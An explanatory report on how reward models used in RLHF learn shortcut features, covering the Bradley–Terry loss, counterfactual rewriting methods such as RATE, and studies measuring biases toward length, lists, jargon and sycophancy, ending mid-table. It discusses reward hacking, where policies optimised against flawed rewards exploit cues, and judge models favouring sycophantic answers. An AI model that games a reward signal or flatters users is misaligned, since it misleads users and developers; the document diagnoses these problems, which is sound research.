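# Diagnosing the shortcut features that reward models learn

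## What is a reward model, and what is a shortcut in one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers people like more. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human judges. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A network trained on enough of these choices can score answers that no person has time to read.

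Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method built around the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style, along with preferences too subtle to quantify. So a reward model whose scores depend on style may be working as its developers intended.

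### From language model to reward model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its final layer turns an internal vector of numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually copy a trained language model and either add a linear layer with one output or replace the final layer with it (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). This new layer is called the reward head, and its output is the score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes from the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and answer.

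Each layer computes an internal vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final layer's hidden state for the last token, so a cue in the answer can affect the score only through the hidden states.

Reward models are trained on preference data. Labelers see a prompt with two or more answers and pick one. Each choice is recorded as three texts: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't include the labeler's reason, so picking an answer because it was correct looks the same as picking it because it was easy to skim. Labelers also disagree enough that accuracy on some older preference datasets tops out between 60 and 70 percent, according to Lambert and colleagues. And a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out.

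### The Bradley–Terry model and the margin

To turn choices into a training signal, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that A would be chosen over B 69 percent of the time. Equal scores give 0.5.

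Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B, in which case training pushes the two scores harder towards the opposite order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The strength of the push from each pair is 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a factor that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) highlights. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

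The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 7.0 and 6.2, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability is still 0.69 and the loss is unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts, because the formula never compares answers to different prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models by taking the median of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own arbitrary constant for each prompt. It therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

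A single score therefore tells someone diagnosing a reward model very little. An answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt isn't necessarily better, even by the model's own standard, than an answer that scores 1.2 on another. The meaningful quantity is the margin, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another answer to the same prompt. Comparing the average score of all answers with lists to the average of all answers without them mixes the effect of lists with the arbitrary constants of the prompts where lists happened to be more common.

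### What developers do with the scores

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model itself, called the policy, to increase its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt affects neither procedure, because the highest-scoring answer stays the same and the average score rises by the same amount whatever the policy does.

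Both procedures select for a high score, whatever produced it. If a reward model adds half a point for a list, then among sixteen answers of about equal merit, one with a list will tend to score highest, and the same will happen on the next prompt. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and what the score measures. They argue that strong optimisation makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data.

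### Why shortcuts arise: a toy dataset

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset, the chosen answer is better and formatted as a list, while the rejected answer is plain prose. Suppose also that the reward model gives an answer *a* points for being the better one and *b* points for being a list. The margin on every training pair is then *a* + *b*. The loss depends only on that sum, so the labels don't determine *a* and *b* individually. The table compares three reward models on a training pair and on a pair where the better answer is prose and the worse one is a list.

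| Reward model | a (better) | b (list) | Margin, training pair | Loss, training pair | Margin, better prose over worse list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards quality | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4 |
| Rewards lists | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | −4 |
| Rewards both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0 |

All three rank every training pair correctly, and would do the same on a held-out test set from the same source. More data of the same kind changes nothing. Longer training doesn't help much either, because at a margin of 4 the loss gradient from each pair has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.018, so a network that has learned the list rule gets almost no correction towards quality. But a single separating pair would give the model that rewards lists a loss of about 4.0, more than ninety-nine ordinary pairs combined.

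The term "shortcut" comes from image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers varied the positions it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. When the training data allow more than one solution, the network's design determines which one it learns. The researchers note that a network that by design cannot use location in this way would not have taken that shortcut.

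Something similar happens with rewards learned from preferences. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots, so they could check the learned reward against a true reward they had written themselves. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. After training on some 52,000 comparisons, the learned reward ranked 97.6 percent of unseen pairs correctly. But in most of the training runs the spoon approached the face from the front, so moving closer to the mouth usually also meant moving further in that direction, and the learned reward relied on the direction. The robot optimised for it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. It succeeded in 60 percent of trials, against 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. In a reaching task, the success rates were 10 percent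 and 83 percent, even though the learned reward had a test accuracy of 96.6 percent. A robot's situation can be described by a short list of numbers, unlike an essay, so the size of these failures is weak evidence about language. But in language too, a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail in this way.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out pairs were nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference tasks. Yet two reward models built on language models pretrained with different seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. These were small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, and some of the disagreements may have been between answers of nearly equal merit.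 Still, the preference data clearly left much about how to rank answers undetermined.

RewardBench, the test set that Lambert and colleagues built for comparing reward models, contains a pattern very close to the one in the toy dataset. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in its mathematics pairs every chosen answer gives the result in a LaTeX box, while every rejected answer gives it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, ranking accuracy could drop from above 95 percent to 73 percent. That is still well above chance, so the scores depended only partly on format. The pattern is in the test set, so the experiment does not show where the reward models learned their sensitivity to format.

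In most real preference data, a cue goes with the chosen answer often but not always. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, deliberately built such a dataset by placing "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer in 80 percent of pairs and before the rejected one in the other 20 percent, which are the separating pairs. A reward model that could judge correctness perfectly would have no use for the phrase, but one that is unsure can lower its loss by using it. The odds are four to one that the answer with the phrase is the chosen one, so the lowest loss comes from adding log 4, or about 1.4, to that answer's margin. A reward model can therefore learn a shortcut simply by minimising its loss correctly, and the worse it is at recognising quality, the more the shortcut will affect its scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise assumes that the surface cues a reward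 model exploits do predict the chosen answer in ordinary preference data.

### What an inconsistency shows

Often the earliest sign of a problem is that the score or ranking changes when nothing relevant has. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines the ranking version as a case where the reward model scores the answer people prefer above the other, but scores it below the other after someone rewords the pair without changing the substance or which answer people would prefer.

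A flipped ranking is safer evidence of a shortcut than a changed score. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which keeps the meaning but worsens the style, so a somewhat lower score would be fair. If both answers are wrapped, both get worse by the same amount and their order should hold. Rankings are also safer when the prompt is reworded, because the arbitrary constant may differ between the old prompt and the new one, which shifts both scores equally and doesn't change the margin between them.

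A flip shows that the score depends on something it should not, but it doesn't show what that is. In one example, Wu and colleagues paraphrase two short answers about sea animals. The better answer stays at three words, while the worse one grows from eight words to fourteen and becomes more formal. If the ranking had flipped, the cause could have been the length, the tone, or a single word. Finding the cause requires rewrites that change one cue at a time.

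The absence of flips is also only weak evidence that a reward model has no shortcut, because the model in the table that rewards only lists would pass any paraphrase test that left the formatting unchanged.

### A working definition

A shortcut is a cue that the reward model relies on even though the cue does not itself make the answer better for the prompt.

A reward model relies on a cue if changing the cue, with everything else held fixed, would change the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write the opposite case as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would be if the cue had the value z. A model that satisfies this equation for all values of the cue does not rely on it. A correlation between cue and score is not enough to show this causal effect. In the toy dataset, even the model that rewards only quality scores every list above its rival, because the lists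 there are the better answers.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines shortcuts by their origin, as features that correlate with the labels in the training data but don't reflect what the developers intended. This report's working definition leaves out the origin, so it also applies to a reward model whose training data is unpublished.

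The words "for that prompt" are needed because the same cue can help in one place and not in another. Numbered steps improve instructions for assembling a shelf but are odd in a letter of condolence. It is harder to decide what counts as "better". Nearly everyone agrees that shape is the intended rule in the example of stars and moons, though Geirhos and colleagues grant that even there the intended rule depends on who is judging. People disagree about whether a warm tone, a careful hedge or extra length improves an answer, and a later section examines how to settle that.

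## How can rewriting an answer show which cue the score depends on?

To test whether a reward model relies on a cue, researchers need two answers that differ only in that cue. Existing answers that differ in one cue usually differ in many other ways too, so researchers take one answer, rewrite it to change only the cue, and score both versions.

### Why comparing averages misleads

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the cue can misstate the cue's effect, although it takes less work than rewriting answers. Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 1 point and every incorrect answer 0 points, regardless of length. The test set has 100 long answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short answers, of which 20 are correct. The long answers average 0.8 points and the short ones 0.2, so length seems to add 0.6 points, although its true effect is zero. A larger test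 set with the same proportions would give the same wrong figure with more apparent certainty.

Statisticians call it confounding when something that goes with the cue also affects the score. Confounding can hide an effect as well as create a false one. If most of the long answers were wrong, a reward model that favoured length might give long and short answers the same average score.

In real data, several cues often occur together. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful answers, uses a control dataset in which the chosen answer is the politer one. The politer answers are also 29 percent longer and contain 37 percent more hedges, and in 41 percent of pairs they have an exclamation mark where the other answer has none. If the polite answers scored higher, the cause could be politeness, length, hedging or exclamation marks. Statistical adjustment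 can remove the influence of measured cues, such as length or hedging, but not of cues that nobody thought to measure.

### The effect of a cue

Medical researchers face a similar problem. They would like to know how the same patient would fare with a drug and without it, but each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. The study of reward models has borrowed their vocabulary. For a prompt x, let y(1) be an answer with the cue and y(0) the same answer without it. The average treatment effect (ATE) of the cue is

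ATE = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)).

Each term is a margin, so the prompt's arbitrary constant cancels out. In an ordinary dataset only one of the two answers exists.

The average can also be taken over part of the dataset. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only the answers that have the cue and measures how much their scores would drop on average without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the answers that lack the cue and measures how much their scores would rise on average with it. If a share p of the answers has the cue, the average effect over the whole dataset is ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

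These numbers can be very different. Suppose 30 percent of answers contain lists, mostly recipes and instructions, and the lists add 1 point on average. The other 70 percent are mostly letters and explanations, which would lose 0.4 points if rewritten as lists. The ATE is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is close to zero even though the reward model reacts strongly to lists in both groups. The ATU is more useful for predicting whether training will push a policy from prose towards lists, because it measures the effect of that change.

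### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates these effects by having a language model rewrite answers. The method starts from a dataset in which each answer has a yes-or-no label for the cue. A property that comes in degrees, such as length, first needs a threshold. GPT-4o then reverses the cue, following instructions such as "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", where {W} might be "positive sentiment" or "longer". Next, GPT-4o rewrites its own rewrite to restore the cue's original value. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the estimate for that answer is the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it. Averaging over the answers that originally had the cue gives the ATT, and averaging over the rest gives the ATU.

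The calculation leaves out the original answer's score because GPT-4o doesn't follow the instruction to change only the cue. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. Its rewrites tend to be well formatted and slightly formal, whatever the original was like. Comparing an original with a single rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of these other changes.

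*RATE* gives an example of an answer that has the cue and also contains typos. The original scores −7.6. GPT-4o removes the cue but also corrects the typos, and the result scores −5.6. When GPT-4o puts the cue back, the typos don't return, and the score stays at −5.6. The original minus the first rewrite is −2.0, which on its own would suggest that the reward model penalises the cue. But the second rewrite minus the first is 0, so the 2-point difference came from the typos.

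A forum answer about video games, which opens in lower case with a repeated word, shows a similar pattern. Reber and colleagues scored it with ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, and it got 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. But when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the result scored 0.147, which leaves a gain from length of only 0.007. Most of the apparent effect of length seems to have come from cleaner writing.

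The direction of the error depends on whether the answer began with the cue. Suppose the cue adds e to the score and the rewriter's tidying adds b. If the answer began without the cue, the rewrite gains both, so a single rewrite estimates the cue's effect as e + b. If the answer began with the cue, the rewrite loses the cue but gains the tidying, so the estimate is e − b. So if tidying raises scores, a single rewrite makes the ATU too high and the ATT too low. In a dataset split evenly between the two kinds of answer, these errors cancel in the ATE if b is the same for both, which could make a single rewrite look more trustworthy than it is. When both versions come from the rewriter, both scores include b, so the difference between them is e.

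### The assumptions behind it

To explain when this cancellation works, Reber and colleagues divide an answer into three parts. W is the cue. Z is everything that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the topic or the language. ξ is everything else that rewriting may change, such as punctuation and word choice.

The method assumes that the score is a sum, r = f(x, W, Z) + g(x, ξ). The cue can interact with the topic, so a list can raise the score of a recipe and lower the score of a poem. But the cue must not interact with ξ, the parts of the answer that rewriting disturbs, so fixing a typo must change the score by the same amount in a list as in prose. The method also assumes that every rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds or removes the cue and whether it is the first or second rewrite.

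For any answer, the expected score of the rewrite with the cue is f(x, 1, Z) plus the average of g over the rewriter's typical style. The expected score of the rewrite without it is f(x, 0, Z) plus the same average. Subtracting the second from the first gives f(x, 1, Z) − f(x, 0, Z), which is the effect of the cue on that answer. The theorem in *RATE* also requires that the scores are bounded, the answers are an independent random sample, and the population contains answers both with and without the cue. Under these conditions, the estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are unbiased, and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Estimates from a single rewrite have no such guarantee, because b does not shrink as researchers add answers.

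A user could test the assumption about ξ by rewriting the answers twice more. If the assumption holds, their average score should not change.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built a case where they could be fairly sure of it. As the reward model, they used a small, accurate classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Making a review longer shouldn't make it more positive, so the effect of length should be close to zero. They drew eleven samples of about 9,000 real reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews were long. That share rose by five percentage points per sample until, in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

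The simple comparison of averages showed a large effect of length as the correlation grew, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. A method that always returned zero would also pass this test, so a companion experiment on ArmoRM is a useful check. Its cue was helpfulness, which ought to raise the score of a decent reward model. The researchers varied how often helpful answers were also complex. The comparison of averages rose with the correlation while RATE stayed nearly constant, and rewriting twice gave steadier results than rewriting once. Nobody knows the true effect in this experiment, so it shows only that the estimate stays stable as the mix of answers changes, and the estimate could still be wrong by a constant amount.

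The two methods gave different results on real reward models. For FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, comparing averages gave a larger length effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have exaggerated its length bias. Other developers had trained a successor to FsfairX to remove several such biases. By RATE's estimates, the successor no longer had a length effect, but it penalised complex answers. A later section covers a study that uses RATE to measure five cues across several reward models.

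Using one rewrite or two gave very different values for all three effects of length on forum answers. The difference alone doesn't show which is right, but the tests on film reviews and helpfulness suggest that two is better. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the rewrites cost only about 60 dollars.

### Where rewriting twice fails

Double rewriting removes changes that happen the same way in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but other changes remain. The table shows three examples from the samples that Reber and colleagues published, all scored by ArmoRM. Each of the last two columns gives the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it.

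| Answer about | Cue | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking your limbs after a stretch | Longer | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Treatments for anxiety | Helpful | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| What a criminal justice degree offers | Positive sentiment | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |

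The answer about stretching began at about 70 words. GPT-4o expanded it to almost 120, partly with padding and partly with a new statement that opposing muscles can create tension. When GPT-4o shortened the text again, it removed mostly padding and kept the new statement. The final version has 56 words, so it is shorter than the original but says more, and the estimated effect of length changes sign. Individual scores are noisy, and RATE is meant for averages over thousands of answers. But if GPT-4o generally adds content when lengthening and keeps it when shortening, averaging won't remove the problem, because the two rewrites no longer differ in the way a long and a short version of the original would.

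The answer about anxiety lost even more in rewriting. Asked for an unhelpful version, GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatment options to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make that helpful, it offered to assist and requested more details about the pills. The remaining text didn't contain enough information to restore the summary. RATE's estimate is slightly negative, although the original scored more than three times as high as either rewrite. GPT-4o never saw the prompt in these experiments, which is one reason it couldn't reconstruct a helpful answer. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the prompt may not matter for sentiment or length but could for helpfulness. They also found that language models with safety training are reluctant to make an answer less helpful, so someone has to read the rewrites to check that they make the intended change.

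GPT-4o made the tone of the answer about the degree negative by reversing its claim, changing "able to" to "unable to". The second rewrite restored both the tone and the claim, so the score recovered, and two rewrites give almost the same estimate as one. The difference of 0.070 could come from sentiment or from accuracy, because the method counts whatever reverses together with the cue as part of the cue.

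The instruction therefore helps define what the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer requests a different change from asking for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information. Some answers can't contain the cue at all. For example, two rewrites turned a neutral question about whether clothes should always be folded to the same size into one about whether they were "annoyingly the same size". The researchers read samples of the rewrites, adjusted the instructions and left out datasets where the cue made no sense. That is good practice, but it means two careful teams could get different estimates for a cue with the same name.

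The assumption that the effects of different features add up can also fail. Suppose a list adds 1 point to the score of a clean answer and nothing to the score of an answer full of typos. GPT-4o has rewritten every text that RATE compares, so the estimate will be close to 1 point, even for a dataset of messy forum posts. This matters less if the reward model will mostly score polished text from another language model, as it usually does during training.

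### Inserting a fixed phrase

If the suspected cue is a particular phrase, a researcher can insert it with a script, which leaves the rest of the answer unchanged and doesn't require a language model. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, came close to this design after noticing that some reward models scored polite replies higher once "the hell" had been inserted. GPT-4o often added the phrase when they asked it to make replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate.

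They collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each of five reward models scored the rude version higher. This gives a skew rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the cue. It was 75 percent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 51 and 56 percent for two models with 0.4 billion, and 30 and 15 percent for two with 8 billion. With 110 pairs, 51 and 56 percent are hard to distinguish from chance, so the rudeness seems not to have affected those two models' scores. Only the model at 75 percent clearly scored rude replies higher. Even 15 percent is uncomfortably high, since hardly anyone would want an assistant's reply to be made ruder. GPT-4o wrote the edits, so some pairs may differ in more than the phrase. Making the edits with a script would rule that out.

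Because the edit is so specific, the result applies to "the hell" and may not carry over to other forms of disrespect. An inserted phrase also makes the answer longer and may fit badly into the sentence. Inserting a neutral phrase of the same length in the same place would show how much of the change in score comes from the insertion itself.

### Neutralising the cues in a chosen answer

An experimenter can also start from a preference pair and remove cues from the chosen answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this with fixed rules for four types of cue. They strip out headings, bullets and bold type, shorten redundant text, delete repetition and filler, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. The prompt and the rejected answer stay the same. If m is the original margin and m′ is the margin after the edit, they record

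margin change = |m − m′|, and a flip whenever m′ < 0.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2. If removing the chosen answer's headings lowers its score to 1.0, the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so the margin change is 1.0 and the preference flips. The sensitivity score for the pair is the average margin change over all its edited versions, plus a weighted share of flips. Liu and colleagues found large margin changes and a noticeable number of flips for several types of cue in an ordinary reward model.

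The margin change equals the absolute change in the chosen answer's score, because the rejected answer's score cancels out. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a reward model that adds a point for headings on half the prompts and subtracts a point on the other half gets the same result as one that always adds a point. Accidental side effects of the edits can cancel out in RATE, but not here, because every change counts as positive. The flip formula, as written, also counts pairs that the reward model ranked incorrectly before the edit, so a high flip count may partly reflect an inaccurate model.

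Fixed rules make fewer unexpected changes than a language model does, and Liu and colleagues add automatic checks. An edited answer must share at least 55 percent of its tokens with the original, or 75 percent for code and 85 percent for mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number. But token overlap is a crude test of meaning, so a shortened answer that has lost its one important caveat can still pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally remove useful information.

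They also acknowledge that they test only chosen answers. If the chosen answers have the headings, removing them helps estimate the ATT (the average effect of headings on the answers that have them), but it doesn't show how much a plain rejected answer would gain from adding headings.

### Edits that reverse a comparison

A contrastive explanation accounts for a single decision of the reward model by identifying edits that would have reversed it. Jiang and colleagues take two answers to a prompt and have GPT-4o make the higher-scored one worse and the lower-scored one better, along one of 15 attributes at a time, such as clarity, verbosity or harmlessness. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to the attribute and then concentrates its changes around them. The reward model then compares each edited answer with the unedited version of the other answer. A reversed order suggests that the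 attribute mattered more to the decision than attributes whose edits left the order unchanged.

In one example, the user asks about betting on dog fights, and the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that avoids the question. When GPT-4o edited that answer to discuss the fights more willingly, its score fell below the other answer's, as it should. But its score rose when an edit made it disrespectful or added incorrect information. Because the answer already had the higher score, these two edits didn't change the ranking, and a simple count of reversals would have missed them.

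This method finds reversals more often than random rewriting does. It found at least one reversing edit for each of the two answers in 69 percent of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset, 80 percent from a helpfulness dataset and 33 percent from HelpSteer2, which has much longer answers. Random rewriting did so in 22, 21 and 4 percent. The share of reversals for an attribute over many comparisons is its preference flip rate. On the harmlessness data, the reward model trained on those data was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness, while two models not trained on them showed a different pattern. This is some evidence that the rates reflect what a model has learned.

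However, a high flip rate doesn't identify a shortcut. Because GPT-4o is told to make the edited answer worse than its rival overall, as well as in the given attribute, a good reward model should often change its ranking. The rate also depends on the original margins. An edit that lowers the score by half a point reverses a comparison with a margin of 0.3 but not one with a margin of 2. On HelpSteer2, when GPT-4o improved the lower-scored answer, one of the three models flipped more often than the other two for every attribute. That model may be more sensitive to edits in general, or its margins may be smaller.

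The results depend heavily on which answer is edited. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by flip rate twice, once for edits to the higher-scored answer and once for edits to the lower-scored one. Across three models and three datasets, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. An attribute whose removal makes the higher-scored answer lose is often not the one whose addition makes the lower-scored answer win, so editing only one side can miss much of what the score depends on.

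*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests one suspected cue by editing two answers. It adds or strengthens the cue in the lower-scored answer, removes or weakens it in the higher-scored one, and rescores both with the reward model. The strictest test requires the first score to rise and the second to fall. If the rewriter's tidying raises scores, it helps produce the rise but works against the fall, so tidying alone is unlikely to pass the test. Unlike RATE, the test doesn't subtract the effect of tidying, so a cue with a small real effect could fail.

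## Do reward models favour long, formatted and technical-sounding answers?

Most reward models score an answer higher when it contains bold text or a list. The effect of length varies more. In one mathematics test, extra words raised the scores from an older reward model and lowered those from newer ones. Jargon raises the score about half the time. People like some of these features too, so a feature's effect on the score suggests a shortcut only if it differs from the feature's effect on human judges.

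### A test of five cues

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). They used 100 questions per cue. The length, structure and jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a specific answer should nearly always be better than a vague one.

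GPT-4o answered each question. The researchers made the pairs with RATE's double rewriting, first strengthening the cue and then weakening it. In their jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the cues. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew what the study was testing, which may have influenced their choices.

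The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference data, which the developer Skywork released. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about reward models trained on other data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each judge reads both answers and picks the better one without scoring either.

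### Skew and miscalibration

For each cue, the study reports the reward model's skew rate and its miscalibration rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose different versions. The human skew rate is the share of pairs in which the majority chose the version with more of the cue. A good reward model should match the human skew rate, even if that is far from 50 percent, and should have a miscalibration rate of zero. The table gives averages over the four reward models, in percent.

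| Cue | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5 | about the same | about 15 |
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 | below 44 |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much lower | above 50 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | above 50 |
| Sycophancy | slightly below 50 | about 50 | about 41 |

Miscalibration averages 39.4 percent across the five cues, and the bound for length follows from that average and the other four figures. With 100 pairs per cue, a rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about ten points either way.

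The reward models favoured jargon more than people did, which their skew rate alone doesn't show. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, close to an even split, while people chose it in only 20.9 percent.

The miscalibration rate should also be compared with what chance would produce. A reward model that chose the jargon version in a random 47.5 percent of pairs would disagree with people in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 49 percent of pairs. The real reward models disagreed in more than half, so nothing suggests that they chose jargon more often when people preferred it. For length, the same calculation gives 53 percent, and the real rate is below 44. The reward models chose the longer version far too often, but they seem to have chosen it somewhat more often when people preferred it too.

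If people and reward models chose at random, but favoured structure as often as they actually do, miscalibration would be 19 percent, not far above the actual 15. The low miscalibration therefore comes mostly from both choosing the structured version nine times out of ten, and is only weak evidence that the reward models recognise the occasional question for which prose is better.

Even a perfect reward model couldn't reach zero miscalibration on these data, because the human labels are noisy. The published agreement figures imply that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs with a clear majority. Three people tossing coins would agree one time in four, or somewhat less often if they sometimes declared a tie. The overall human preference for shorter answers is therefore more reliable than the label on any single pair. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, where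 the judges were unanimous on more than half of the pairs with a clear majority.

The language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 percent. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did, although they often disagreed with people about which sycophantic answers were better.

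Some pairs may differ in more than the intended cue. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is prose, while the vague one is a series of short items with headings such as "Data Utilization". The same reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of the structure pairs, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. For structure, the published prompt for GPT-4o's second rewrite has the same instruction as the sycophancy prompt, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If the researchers did use that prompt, both versions would have kept their lists, and the structure result would not measure a preference for structure.

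### How a tiny bonus produces a high skew rate

The skew rate measures how often a margin is positive but not how large it is. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for a list and is otherwise perfect. In a counterfactual pair with identical content, the version with the list always wins, so the skew rate is 100 percent. But the list doesn't change the ranking if one answer is better by even 0.1 points. The skew rate can also understate a bias. A reward model that adds 3 points for lists on half the prompts and subtracts 0.01 on the rest has a skew rate of only 50 percent.

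In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used FsfairX to score two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. One was short and correct, while the other was long, had bold text and invented an "autumn hormone". The false answer scored −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. This margin of 0.0156 is nearly as small as the one in the first example, and in the Bradley–Terry model it means a 50.4 percent chance that people would choose the false answer. A count of wins ignores the size of the margin and records a loss for the correct answer. The result is still bad, because the invented hormone should have lowered the score by far more than good formatting could raise it.

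*SteerRM* (2026) measures a formatting effect as the score of an answer in Markdown minus the score of the same content in plain text. (Markdown is the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type.) Each reward model has its own scale, so the effect needs to be compared with the model's usual margin between better and worse answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the average margin between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 was 10.7 points for one recent reward model and 2.8 for another. A one-point bonus for a list would be about a tenth of the average margin for the first model and more than a third for the second.

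Another way to judge an effect's size is to put the cue on the worse answer and see whether that answer wins. RM-Bench, a test set that *Patterning in Practice* describes, has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, the incorrect answer has it in the Hard pairs, and both have the same style in the Normal pairs. Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent.

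| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| INF | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

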